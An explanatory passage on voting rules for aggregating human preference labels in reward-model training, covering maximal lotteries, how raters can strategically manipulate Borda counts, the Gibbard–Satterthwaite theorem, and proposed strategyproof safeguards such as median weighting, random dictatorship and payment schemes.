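Maximal lotteries handle exact copies well, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can change the result however close they are to the original. For example, suppose 50.1% of raters prefer A to B, so the lottery always picks A. If we add a rewording of A that 60% of raters prefer to the original but only 49.9% prefer to B, the three answers form a cycle and the lottery picks B 98% of the time. Little is lost, since raters are almost evenly split between B and either version of A, but adding a reworded answer has almost completely changed the policy's behaviour.

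Developers can use linear programming, a standard method, to calculate a maximal lottery for a short list of replies once they know the win probability for every pair. A preference model can predict these probabilities, but comparing every pair among 64 replies takes 2,016 predictions, while a reward model produces only 64 scores.

None of the rules always finds the reply with the highest average utility. The majority standard picks it in version 1 of the five raters' utilities, and the Borda count picks it in version 2. Nash learning has the better worst-case guarantee when people's choices reflect how much they care.

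### How raters can manipulate a Borda count

So far, the raters have answered honestly. But suppose two of the three who favour A realise that B is its main rival and falsely rank B last:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest points | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Points if two raters rank A, C, B | 6 | 5 | 4 |

A now wins. One false ballot would only have produced a tie at 6 points. The two raters who favour B can't counter this, because they already rank B first and A last. The lie raises the average utility from 1 to 6 under version 1 of the utilities, but lowers it from 0.94 to 0.6 under version 2.

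If both sides try this, the result can be much worse. Suppose 49 raters rank the replies A, B, C, another 49 rank them B, A, C, and two rank them C, A, B. If everyone in the two large groups ranks their second choice last, C wins with 102 points to A's 100 and B's 98, even though 98 of the 100 raters think C is the worst reply.

Raters who see only pairs can misreport in the same way. A supporter of A has no reason to lie about A against B or A against C, but can choose C over B whenever that pair comes up. For the five raters, A overtakes B once B's win rate against C falls below 80%, so more than a third of A's supporters would have to lie about this pair. With 40 contractors, 24 of whom favoured A, at least nine supporters would have to lie.

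In ordinary training, a rater who wanted to misreport would also need to know which reply might beat their favourite. Most pairs get one label, and a rater may never see the same reply again, so lying about a single pair achieves little. A more practical strategy is to mark down a whole type of reply, such as any that expresses a certain political view, and let the reward model generalise. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which labellers misreport their preferences to reinforce narratives they favour. Paid contractors may not care enough about the result to do this, but members of an organised campaign might.

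### Why changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem

Under the majority standard, none of the original five raters can gain by lying. A's three supporters already get their favourite, and the other two can't outvote them. But the *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* shows that a voter can gain by lying in some cases unless the rule makes one voter a dictator, whose favourite always wins. The theorem applies to rules that pick a single winner without using chance, when at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order.

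Maximal lotteries can also reward misreporting, even though they use chance. Suppose three raters rank the replies A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, A, B. A beats both of the others, so the lottery always picks A. If the second rater falsely reports B, C, A, the majorities form a cycle and the lottery picks each reply with probability one third. The second rater gains if they prefer B to A more strongly than they prefer A to C.

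Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to show that if no rater can ever gain by lying, a training method with k raters can guarantee at most 1/k of the highest possible average utility, or 2.5% for 40 raters. This limit describes the worst case, in which the method follows one rater whose interests conflict with everyone else's, or chooses between two options that hardly anyone values.

They also prove that a method without protection against misreporting can give bad results. Some methods estimate each rater's utilities separately and then maximise the average, so a single rater can ruin the result by pretending to care enormously about a feature that matters to nobody else. This kind of exaggeration doesn't work in a Borda count, because each ballot has a fixed number of points.

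### Proposed safeguards

Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method uses a median instead of an average. It estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature of a reply, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses a policy that does well even if these estimates are somewhat wrong. If five raters give a feature weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the median is 3, and it stays at 3 if the last rater claims a weight of 1,000. It also stays at 3 if that claim is sincere, so the strength of a real preference can have no effect on the result.

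The most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons from each rater. This guarantee assumes that a policy can adjust each feature independently, which is unrealistic for features such as length and detail. One term in the bound on lost utility scales as k/√n, where k is the number of raters. If we ignore the other factors in that term, reducing it to 0.1 with 40 raters would take 160,000 comparisons from each rater.

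Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the theorem by considering only questions with two answers, such as which of two patients should get a kidney. If a vote settles each question separately, and a person's total utility is the sum of their utilities from all the answers, someone who lies about a question can only make its answer worse for themselves. This works for a fixed set of two-way choices, but not for choosing one reply from many, where the answers to different pairs can form a cycle.

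With a *random dictatorship*, raters can't gain by lying about longer lists either. It picks a rater at random and follows that rater's preferences, so a report matters only when its author is chosen. For the five raters, it chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%. The average utility is 4.0 in version 1, where the best reply gives 6, and 0.74 in version 2, where the best reply gives 0.94.

In the worst case, a random dictatorship loses almost all the available utility, because it lets a large group's weak preferences override a small group's strong ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues found limited losses in four sets of real choices, about kidneys, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. They also prove that ordinary training on pooled comparisons gives raters no reason to lie if they make no mistakes and the model reproduces the split in their votes. A model trained to seek the highest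 reward doesn't reproduce that split, so raters again have a reason to lie.

Other researchers have proposed paying raters in ways that make honesty profitable. Many of these schemes adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from economics, which charges each person for the loss their report causes others. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical.
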